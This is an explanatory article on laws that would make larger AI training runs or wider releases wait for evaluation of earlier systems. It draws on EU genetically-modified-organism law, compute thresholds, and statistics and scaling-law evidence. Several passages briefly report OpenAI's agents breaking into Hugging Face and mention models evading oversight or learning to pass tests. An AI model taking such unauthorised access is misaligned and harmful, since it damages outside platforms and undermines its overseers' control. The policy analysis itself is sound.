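# Laws that make larger AI training runs or wider deployment wait for evaluation of earlier systems

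## What a scale-up gate is

A scale-up gate is a legal condition that forbids a larger step until someone has evaluated and accepted the evidence from an earlier system, trial or stage. Regulators of medicines and genetically modified crops have used such conditions for decades. More recently, researchers and legislators have discussed applying them to the largest AI models, so that a developer would have to wait before starting a bigger training run or offering a model to more people.

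The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) states the idea plainly for genetically modified organisms, whose genetic material people have altered in ways that do not occur through mating or natural recombination. Under the "step by step" principle in Recital 24, a developer may gradually loosen containment and enlarge the release, "but only if evaluation of the earlier steps" shows, for human health and the environment, that the next step can follow. For example, a modified maize plant would move from a closed greenhouse to a field trial and only then to farms. The reason, given in Recital 4, is that organisms can reproduce and cross borders, so the effects of releasing them may be irreversible.

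A recital explains a law but imposes no requirements itself. Von Kries and Winter (2011), in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, concluded that under EU law the principle is not a separate requirement for authorisation, but guides how authorities should interpret the articles that do set requirements. Austria made it a binding precondition in its own gene technology act. China's 2001 regulation names three sizes of field test and requires each new request to include a report on the earlier stages, but von Kries and Winter found its approval standard rather vague. The effect of writing "step by step" into a law therefore depends mostly on the detailed provisions.

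### The seven parts

Any scale-up gate has seven parts, and a drafter who omits one leaves a court or an agency to supply it. The EU directive, as adopted in 2001 and since amended, covers all seven.

| Part | What it settles | The 2001 directive's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The act that must wait | Releasing the organism into the environment; later, placing it on the market |
| Trigger | The fact that brings an act under the gate | Use of a genetic technique that the directive covers, however small the release |
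| Evidence | What the applicant must show | A risk assessment and, before marketing, the results of earlier releases, inside or outside the EU |
| Certifier | Whose acceptance opens the gate | A national authority; for marketing, other member states and the European Commission may object |
| Standard of acceptance | How convincing the evidence must be | The authority must be satisfied that the release will be safe for health and the environment |
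| Default rule | What follows if nobody decides by the deadline | The step stays barred until written consent arrives |
| Ways out | Waiver, expiry, appeal | Lighter procedures for familiar organisms; market consent expires after ten years at most; a refused applicant may try another country's authority |

The default rule matters a great deal because it determines what happens when an authority is late. An authority has 90 days to answer a request for a trial release, not counting time spent waiting for further information from the applicant. If the authority misses that deadline, the applicant still may not proceed. The default is the opposite when a market consent comes up for renewal. A company that applies at least nine months before expiry may keep selling under the old conditions until the authorities reach a final decision. The directive also required the Commission to report in 2003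 on whether experience justified "implicit consent" in the lighter procedure for trial releases, which would have let applicants proceed if the authority did not answer in time.

The standard of acceptance is looser than the word "safe" suggests. The applicant must produce the evidence, but in the application files that von Kries and Winter studied, assessors and authorities often waived further studies because they considered the assumed risk "negligible" or "tolerable".

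For AI, the evidence might be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The usual candidate for the trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that governments use compute as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which are often unknown until after training or even after release.

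### Three things that resemble a gate

Under a duty to publish, a developer may proceed once it has disclosed the required information. Most recent American state laws on frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) are of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act centre on written safety frameworks, risk assessment and disclosure. Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation, but this is a gate only if the model must wait for the evaluator's acceptance. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release, though bills before Congress would go further.

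A stop order halts something already under way. The EU directive allows for stop orders as well as a gate. An authority that learns of new risks may suspend or end a trial it has approved, and a member state may provisionally ban a product already on the market. CSIS reports an American example from 12 June 2026, when the federal government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. If officials do nothing, a gate keeps the activity barred, whereas an activity subject only to a stop order continues. A gate that treats officials' silence as consent therefore works much like a stop order with a waiting period.

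Like a scale-up gate, a single approval blocks a step until a regulator agrees, but it doesn't require results from a smaller system. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually pre-approve particular training runs based on a company's evidence about expected capabilities and risks, its security measures and its testing plans. A regulator could grant that approval based only on forecasts and security measures. The approval becomes a scale-up gate if the law makes it depend on the evaluation results of an earlier model or a smaller run.

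### How a frontier model comes about, and where a gate could stand

A frontier model begins with pre-training. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the data well. According to Belfield, training the most capable systems takes months and a large share of a company's computing power, so very few companies attempt it. The earliest gate would come before pre-training starts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled mainly on American aircraft certification, would have the regulator grant a "Training Authorization" covering the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress and checks on security.

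Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. This can add a good deal of capability, which a gate placed only at the start of pre-training may miss. A law could place another gate before a large reinforcement-learning run, or at checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints to see how predictable and manageable progress is.

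The next stage is internal use, when staff, and increasingly automated agents, work with the model inside the company. Laws that define the step as "release" do not cover this stage, which can last as long as the developer likes. Internal use carries its own risks, including theft. The weights are in effect a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* points out that a thief who copies it has in effect trained the model, whether or not the developer meant to release it. Company policies cover this stage unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades oversight.

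Developers tend to release models in stages. In a limited release, the developer admits only selected customers or testers, or withholds some functions from everyone else. For example, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features of Astra, a model OpenAI announced that year. General release opens the model to the public, though it still runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. A gate could apply before either stage or between them, triggered by the number of users or the range of functions. Belfield uses the term "release gate regulation" for the version in which regulators authorise deployment based on independent tests.

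Some developers also publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model and alter it, including its safeguards. Nobody can recall every copy, so a stop order issued after publication achieves little. This stage is the one most like sowing a modified plant in open country, and a gate before it is the last one that can bind the developer.

Companies already test at several of these points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI held itself back at more than one of these points while developing its Astra model. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards. Axios'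 *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until those safeguards were in place. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

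OpenAI had also tightened internal use that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time before restoring them. These measures closely resemble a gate, with a step, a capability trigger and evidence. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, and a White House official called its notice to the government voluntary. A company can also rewrite its own framework, which it cannot do with a statute.

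### Evidence from the last model, or from this one

An "earlier" system can be a previous model, usually a smaller one that has been in use for some time, or an earlier stage of the model now awaiting permission, such as a checkpoint or a period of internal use. Which kind is available to evaluate depends largely on whether the gate comes before training or before release. Before training begins, the new model does not exist, so the certifier has to rely on previous models, smaller experiments and forecasts. Before release, the certifier can test the model itself.

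EU law on modified organisms has separate rules for applying findings about one organism to another and for testing a single organism in stages. Under the "case-by-case" rule, as von Kries and Winter explain, an authority may not apply risk findings about one organism to another without proper scrutiny. The "step by step" rule governs how knowledge about a single organism is gathered as its containment is reduced. An applicant may cite someone else's study to avoid a test, but where the position of an inserted gene could matter, that study must concern the same modified organism. AI has no such settled rule and plainly needs one. OpenAI had assessed its models before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, one level below Critical. Even if those assessments were sound, a certifier could not have concluded from them that Astra would stay at High.

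Evidence about the same model can mislead as well. Von Kries and Winter reject the bare statement that earlier steps revealed no harm, because nothing guarantees that anyone ran the right tests. They also found that, under the EU scheme, authorities cannot order a test at one step purely to inform the next. An authority can refuse the next step because that information is missing, but by then the trial that could have produced it is over. A gate for AI would have the same weakness if the law required a trial period without specifying what the developer must measure.

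### The case for and the case against

The case for gates is that some harms cannot be undone, and a smaller trial is often the only way to learn about them while the damage is still bearable. A developer that stands to gain from going ahead will not always stop when everyone else would want it to.

But delay also harms people, including those whom a useful product would have reached sooner, and it can last for years, as it did with EU approvals for genetically modified crops. Evidence from the small system may also not apply to the large one, in which case the public bears the harm of waiting and learns little about the risk.

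*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both considerations into one economic model. A technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. In each period, a firm can raise its scale or hold it, but never lower it. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. Society gains from greater scale if the technology is good and loses if it is bad, while the firm's payoff gives more weight to the gains or less to the losses. The regulator sets a cap for each period, with no charge at or below it and an infinite penalty above it, and adjusts the cap as information comes in. If the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself given what it knows, no other rule in the class the paper studies gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns. The intuition is that the firm is more eager to scale up than society is,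 so if the firm chooses to stay below the cap, society should want it to stay there too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar answer for risky research: a fixed tax with a hard quota on experiments. It starts from the observation that developers who disagree with a regulator have little reason to report their beliefs honestly.

The proof gives decent support for a hard limit that moves with evidence. A scale-up gate is one such limit, in which the cap stays fixed until a certifier accepts the results. The proof gives weaker support for any actual gate, because it assumes a regulator that sets the cap correctly given its information and moves it promptly when that information changes. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since people learned a great deal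 from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

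## Choosing the step and the trigger

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can change its cap whenever new information arrives, but a legislator has to decide in advance which step must wait and what measurable fact makes it wait. The developer and the regulator should both be able to establish that fact before the step is taken, and the fact should be at least somewhat related to the danger. No trigger yet proposed for AI meets both requirements well.

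### Training compute

Most laws use training compute as the trigger because a developer can know it early. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such models as having "systemic risk" and requires their providers to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

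American legislators have set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California, New York and Illinois measures with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in 2026, and finds that their definitions of a frontier model largely agree and use this threshold. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that grew out of that draft, uses it too. None of these measures makes a training run wait for the evaluation of an earlier model, but a law that did could use the same threshold.

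The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate training compute. The first approximates it, for many large language models, as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). The second multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak operations per second and the share of that peak they achieve. A regulator can check one estimate against the other.

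Training compute is only loosely related to danger. The Commission wouldn't count a model that used 10^24 operations to learn chess or weather forecasting as general-purpose, although it would count most language models trained with that much compute. The AI Act allows for this by only presuming that a model above its compute threshold is among the most advanced. The provider may argue otherwise, but it carries the burden of proof, must comply in the meantime, and can't base its argument on safeguards it has added. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. A gate could use the same arrangement, which allows errors to be corrected either way without letting the developer proceed during the dispute.

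### What counts towards the line

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 23.3 trillion tokens. By the first formula, that takes about 7 × 10^25 operations. The developer then runs reinforcement learning for 58 days on 20,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations per second. That adds about 4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^26. Neither run alone reaches the American threshold of 10^26, so the model crosses it only if the law counts both.

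The FRONTIER Act would count the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward one total. The AI Act likewise refers to "cumulative" computation. A law that counted each run separately would not cover this model and would give developers a reason to split runs.

Even a cumulative rule must specify which operations count. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts, some of which never affect the weights. If generating attempts took 3 × 10^25 of the 4 × 10^25 operations and the law excluded that computation, the total would fall to 8 × 10^25 and the law would not cover the model. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate non-public synthetic data (training material produced by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

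Providers may leave out computation for testing, for failed experiments and for training the auxiliary models that score a model's answers. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This last exclusion could matter a great deal for a gate, because a model could stay below the line while learning much of what a parent above it had learned. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation can give developers comparable capabilities for substantially less computation.

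Estimates are also imprecise. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so the true figure behind a reported 9 × 10^25 could be as high as 1.17 × 10^26. This imprecision matters little for a duty to notify, but a gate needs a rule for borderline cases, such as using the upper end of the estimate.

Timing is also a problem, because in the example the model crosses 10^26 about six weeks into reinforcement learning, when stopping would be expensive. The gate would work better if it applied to the planned total before the first run began. The Commission already expects providers to estimate their total before large-scale pre-training starts, to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold, and otherwise to keep monitoring their compute.

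### Why a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take between about 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 operations a year from now.

| | Threefold gain a year | Sixtyfold gain a year |
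|---|---|---|
| Operations needed after one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Operations needed after two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Time until 10^25 operations suffice | About 25 months | About 7 months |

The studies probably disagree partly because they define equal capability differently, and partly because they differ on whether to count better data and later training as well as better pre-training. The highest rate may not hold for every capability, or for long. But even the lowest rate would close the gap between the American and European thresholds in about two years. The range is too wide for a legislature to write a schedule of automatic reductions with any confidence.

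*The Closing Window* concludes that regulators would have to lower the compute threshold as dangerous models need less compute to train, and that controlling them through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train one. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

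As developers spend more on training, more models pass any fixed threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on a report of an internal note, had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

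These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. It has to rise if it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, which is how Belfield describes the 10^26 standard, but it has to fall if it is meant to cover every model capable of a given harm. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its threshold but not lower it, even though the official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary and allows changes in either direction.

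For a gate meant to prevent irreversible harm, the second purpose seems better. A model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safe just because a rival's model is more capable, though defences may have improved in the meantime. At a minimum, the regulator should be able to raise or lower the threshold.

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Letting a model reason at length, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer, can raise its performance without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that uses heavy inference. It finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares imposes a duty based on inference.

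*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a system that used a hundredth of the training compute and a hundred times the inference compute would get the same score. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and a regulator would have trouble applying it before release because users partly decide how much inference to buy. A gate could instead require evaluation at a stated inference budget and treat any larger budget as a new step.

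### Money, users and tested capability

Training cost is easy to explain and is recorded in a company's accounts. But computation gets cheaper, so a fixed sum buys a larger model every year, and a company has some freedom to divide the cost of chips and staff between projects. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Under such a double test, the law stops covering a model of a given size once it costs less than $100 million to train.

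Revenue and total spending reveal little about any particular model, so they are better suited to deciding which developers can afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act uses them this way. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to file basic reports. A "large" developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, counting its affiliates. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, and only this group would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government.

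Because each tier requires both amounts, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would remain in the lowest tier. The earlier discussion draft had a wider gap because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required revenue above $50 million even for the basic category. That would have left out a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. A revenue requirement would apply to a company only after its product succeeds, which may be well after its most dangerous training run.

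The number of users measures how many people a fault could reach. It suits a law that delays wider deployment until evaluation, and China uses user thresholds for some AI services. It is less useful at earlier stages, because a model in internal use has no outside users but can still cause harm. One malicious customer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and one account can run many copies of a model at once. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the users reliably.

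Tested capability is the trigger most closely tied to the danger. A law could hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, even if the model was cheap to train. But a model must exist before anyone can test it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the capability. The law must also name the tests, which become less useful as models learn to pass them. The EU's AI Act calls for benchmarks and other indicators of high-impact capabilities, but the criteria remain unfinished, and LexisNexis reported that the Commission had put off work on systemic-risk criteria in 2026. Compute remains the trigger in practice, partly because there is no agreed alternative.

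A trigger could also depend on how fast capability grows, and the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress contains growth bounds. Such a trigger would catch a sudden jump that a fixed threshold might miss. But it needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal changes in capability, and existing tests don't provide one. A company catching up with its rivals would also improve quickly while adding little to the danger already in the world, and the leader could pass a dangerous level through a series of small improvements.

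### One line or a ladder of steps

A single threshold at 10^26 operations imposes the same requirement whether a developer's next model uses twice or a hundred times the training compute of its last one. Under a ladder, the developer may train models using up to a fixed multiple of the compute of the last one evaluated, and must wait for a new evaluation before going further.

A smaller multiple between steps reduces the risk of surprise but adds delay. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times that of GPT-2, and suggested in 2024 that another jump of that size was possible by 2030. A ladder would divide such a jump into seven stages with fourfold steps, or four with tenfold steps. A ladder also moves up with the technology, so the legislature does not have to keep revising an absolute figure. It still needs a minimum training size below which it does not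 apply, so that it does not hold back university experiments.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic voluntarily committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed without any advances in training technique. Anthropic also aimed to design tests that would give warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval, a model should not have been able to pass from safe to dangerous between two tests.

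In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed schedule with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A fourfold gain in effective compute still required a full assessment, as did six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had favoured frequency over thoroughness. The version of the policy in force since February 2026 is organised around published Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

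A threshold set in effective compute accounts for efficiency gains, so it does not become outdated as a fixed line does, but estimates of those gains vary widely. If a developer uses four times as much raw compute after a year in which efficiency has tripled, effective compute rises twelvefold. At the highest estimate of efficiency gains, it rises 240-fold. A company can use its own judgement to manage that uncertainty, but under a statute the estimate would determine whether a run was lawful, so someone other than the developer would have to make it. A limit on raw compute is easier to enforce, and a legislature could allow for efficiency gains by choosing a smaller multiple.

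### Before training, internal use or release

What a certifier can learn improves as the model takes shape, but so does the model's capacity to do harm.

| Gate | What the certifier can examine | Harm already possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, earlier models, forecasts, security plans | None from the new model |
| Before internal use | The trained model, tested in isolation | Theft of the weights; accidents during testing |
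| Before release | The model with its safeguards, and the record of internal use | Theft; misuse by staff; harm from agents the developer runs |

Refusing approval costs the developer least before training, when it has yet to spend most of the money. Belfield compares approval at this point with the permission that regulators require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The developer has to reserve computing power in advance, and that reservation can trigger the review. However, the certifier has to rely on forecasts before the model is trained, so it will sometimes refuse a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

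At release, the certifier has the best evidence and can do more than approve or refuse. Belfield suggests that regulators could ask for further tests, stronger safeguards or additional fine-tuning. But the developer may have spent billions of dollars by then, and the pressure to approve will be greater. A check at release also comes too late for harm that begins inside the company, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

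A gate before internal use avoids both problems to some extent, because the certifier can test the actual model while few people have access to it. Defining the step is harder. Testing a model means running it, so the law would have to permit evaluation in isolation while forbidding ordinary work. The FRONTIER Act already makes a similar distinction for outsiders, since giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment. The Act would also require large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally, and to send the government a summary of the risks, normally every three months. A very large developer's independent assessor would have to examine those risks and recommend corrections where it found weaknesses. In the EU, the European Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, including use in processes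 that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights.

Internal use is also the hardest step to observe, because nothing visible outside the company shows when it begins. A legislature that wanted gates before training, internal use and release could base each one on information available at that point. The gate before training would use planned compute, and the gates before internal use and release would use tested capability. User numbers would apply only to later expansion. A gate before training is easiest to justify when the new run would use much more compute than the last, because results from the previous model are then least likely to hold.

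### Updates to a released model

A developer can change a released model considerably without another large training run, for example by fine-tuning the weights, connecting the model to new tools, letting it work unattended for longer or publishing the weights. If the evaluation requirement applies only to "new" models, approval of a modest first version could cover all later changes.

The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's large pre-training run and all later development by the same provider as one model. The provider must keep assessing systemic risk throughout, including before key decisions, so updates remain covered by the AI Act. But if a gate used this definition, one acceptance could cover years of changes. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. *Hardware-Level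 Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach its threshold, and a gate that used the same fraction would miss most of the changes that matter.

The FRONTIER Act has a broader trigger, "substantial modification". It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing weights or adding a feature, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is partly circular, because someone must judge the risk to know whether the law requires a risk assessment. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria. Even with those criteria, the developer could publish its report at the moment of deployment, so the bill would not require any delay.

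A modification trigger can also discourage improvement. The EU has a separate category of high-risk AI systems, used for purposes such as recruitment and credit assessment. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that if a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules for it begin to apply, it generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company therefore has a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even where a redesign would make it safer.

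For a frontier model, a better trigger would measure change since the last accepted evaluation. It could apply when added training compute passes a stated fraction of the original, when scores on a fixed set of tests rise by a specified amount, or when the developer gives the model new powers, such as internet access. The compute fraction would have to be far below a third. Developers should be able to release security repairs and stronger safeguards at once and have them evaluated afterwards, because delaying them leaves the public using the more dangerous version.

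## What evidence from an earlier system can show about a larger one

After choosing the step and the trigger, a legislature has to specify what evidence would let the developer go ahead. A developer of frontier models could offer five main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | That a model can do a given task | Whether better prompts, tools or more time would bring out further abilities |
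| Safeguard tests | That particular attacks failed against particular protections | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Incident records | That a kind of failure happens in practice | How often, unless someone also counted uses and looked for failures |
| Monitored limited release | How often a model fails under the conditions of that release | How often it would fail with more users, longer tasks or new tools |
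| Safety case | Whether all the evidence together supports a conclusion about risk | Dangers that its authors did not think of |

Passing a capability test proves that a system has an ability, but failing one may not rule the ability out. Incident records are hard to interpret without a count of uses, since ten incidents in a thousand uses are much more worrying than ten in ten million. The records also depend on patchy reporting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

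A limited release can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after a series of incidents, then built new tests from the failures. It found that improving the model's results on those tests made its behaviour safer in production. It also concluded that tests are most useful when their tasks resemble real use, including in length.

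### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials of a model and sees no serious failure. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, and smaller for any higher rate. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. In general, n clean trials give a ceiling of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.)

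Even a low failure rate can produce many failures when a system is widely used. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses.

| Clean independent trials | Highest failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

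The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. The same problem arises when people use miles driven without a serious crash to estimate how safe self-driving cars are.

The rule also depends on three assumptions, and tests of AI models often violate them. First, the trials must be independent. If the developer ran 100 scenarios 100 times each, and each scenario nearly always turns out the same way, the 10,000 trials provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the ceiling rises to about 3%. Second, someone must notice every failure. A monitor that catches only half of them doubles the ceiling, to 6 in 10,000. Third, the trials must resemble later use. A random sample of ordinary requests puts no ceiling on the failure rate when a user searches for a request that gets past the safeguards.

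A developer can learn more from the same number of trials by estimating how likely the model was to give a harmful answer, even when it did not give one. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this probability for each test query, then tracks how the highest probabilities grow as the set of queries gets larger. With 1,000 queries, the growth from the top 1% to the top 0.1% supports a forecast for the top 0.001%, the level that matters in a deployment of 100,000 queries. The study reports accurate forecasts for behaviours ranging from giving out dangerous chemical information to seeking power, although the results can depend on the choice of test set.

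*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such a forecast can go wrong because real use may contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The paper proposes training the system so that small samples better predict its worst failures, and reports little or no loss of safety or performance. But no extrapolation from a test set can account for a type of request that is missing from it, so a certifier would need a separate reason to believe that the test set covers the uses that matter.

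### From smaller models to larger ones

The discussion so far concerns a single model. A law that delays a training run until earlier systems are evaluated requires a harder inference, from existing models to a larger one that has not yet been trained.

Researchers can forecast very well how accurately a larger model will predict text. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted a formula to small models and forecast this accuracy to within 0.47% for a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the largest scale used in the fit. Across all the paper's test cases, the error averaged 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the older Chinchilla scaling law.

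In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a capability threshold. OpenAI would like shared safety standards to base these thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

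A larger difficulty is that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is an uneven guide to what the model can do, which is what the public cares about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly as models got better at predicting text. On the other 28, results got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The last pattern, which the paper calls "breakthrough" scaling, is the most worrying for laws that rely on evaluations of earlier systems, because tests on the smaller models would have given little warning of the jump.

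Some apparent jumps in performance disappear when researchers score the task differently, but others persist. The trends also depend on how the experiments are set up. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure perplexity could reverse which of two sets of training data looked better. Scores on one common-sense reasoning test followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. Their paper draws on only two projects, and they acknowledge that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

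They have since made some progress. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which all three co-wrote, drops the assumption that every task follows the same sort of curve. The team trained a neural network to predict a model's later results from its earlier ones. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data.

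*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also reports good results. It fitted a formula to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below three percentage points. But the largest of those models used about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a 2,500th of the American threshold of 10^26. The fit also excluded any run that scored less than five points above chance. This is reasonable for fitting a curve, but it means the method can't predict performance on a task until some smaller model can already do it a little. It therefore can't predict a dangerous ability that no existing model has, which is the case a certifier would worry about most.

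Predictions with low average error can therefore still be badly wrong about a particular task. Later training adds uncertainty because it can give models with similar compute very different abilities, as research cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) shows. These studies support requiring evaluations between small increases in scale. At least one prediction method has held up over a fourfold increase, though only for much smaller models, and a hundredfold increase is outside the range over which it held up.

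### Whether good behaviour carries over

Safety depends on a model's behaviour as well as its capabilities, but there is less research on predicting behaviour before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduced a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 sets of fine-tuning data and 16 kinds of failure. Each question asks whether training a given model on given data will produce a given failure. In one version, the forecaster also sees what happened when weaker models were trained on the same data. The paper found that frontier language models are not naturally good at making these forecasts. Its own method uses the failure's frequency in weaker models as one input, along with its frequency in the target model before fine-tuning and a language model's assessment of the data.

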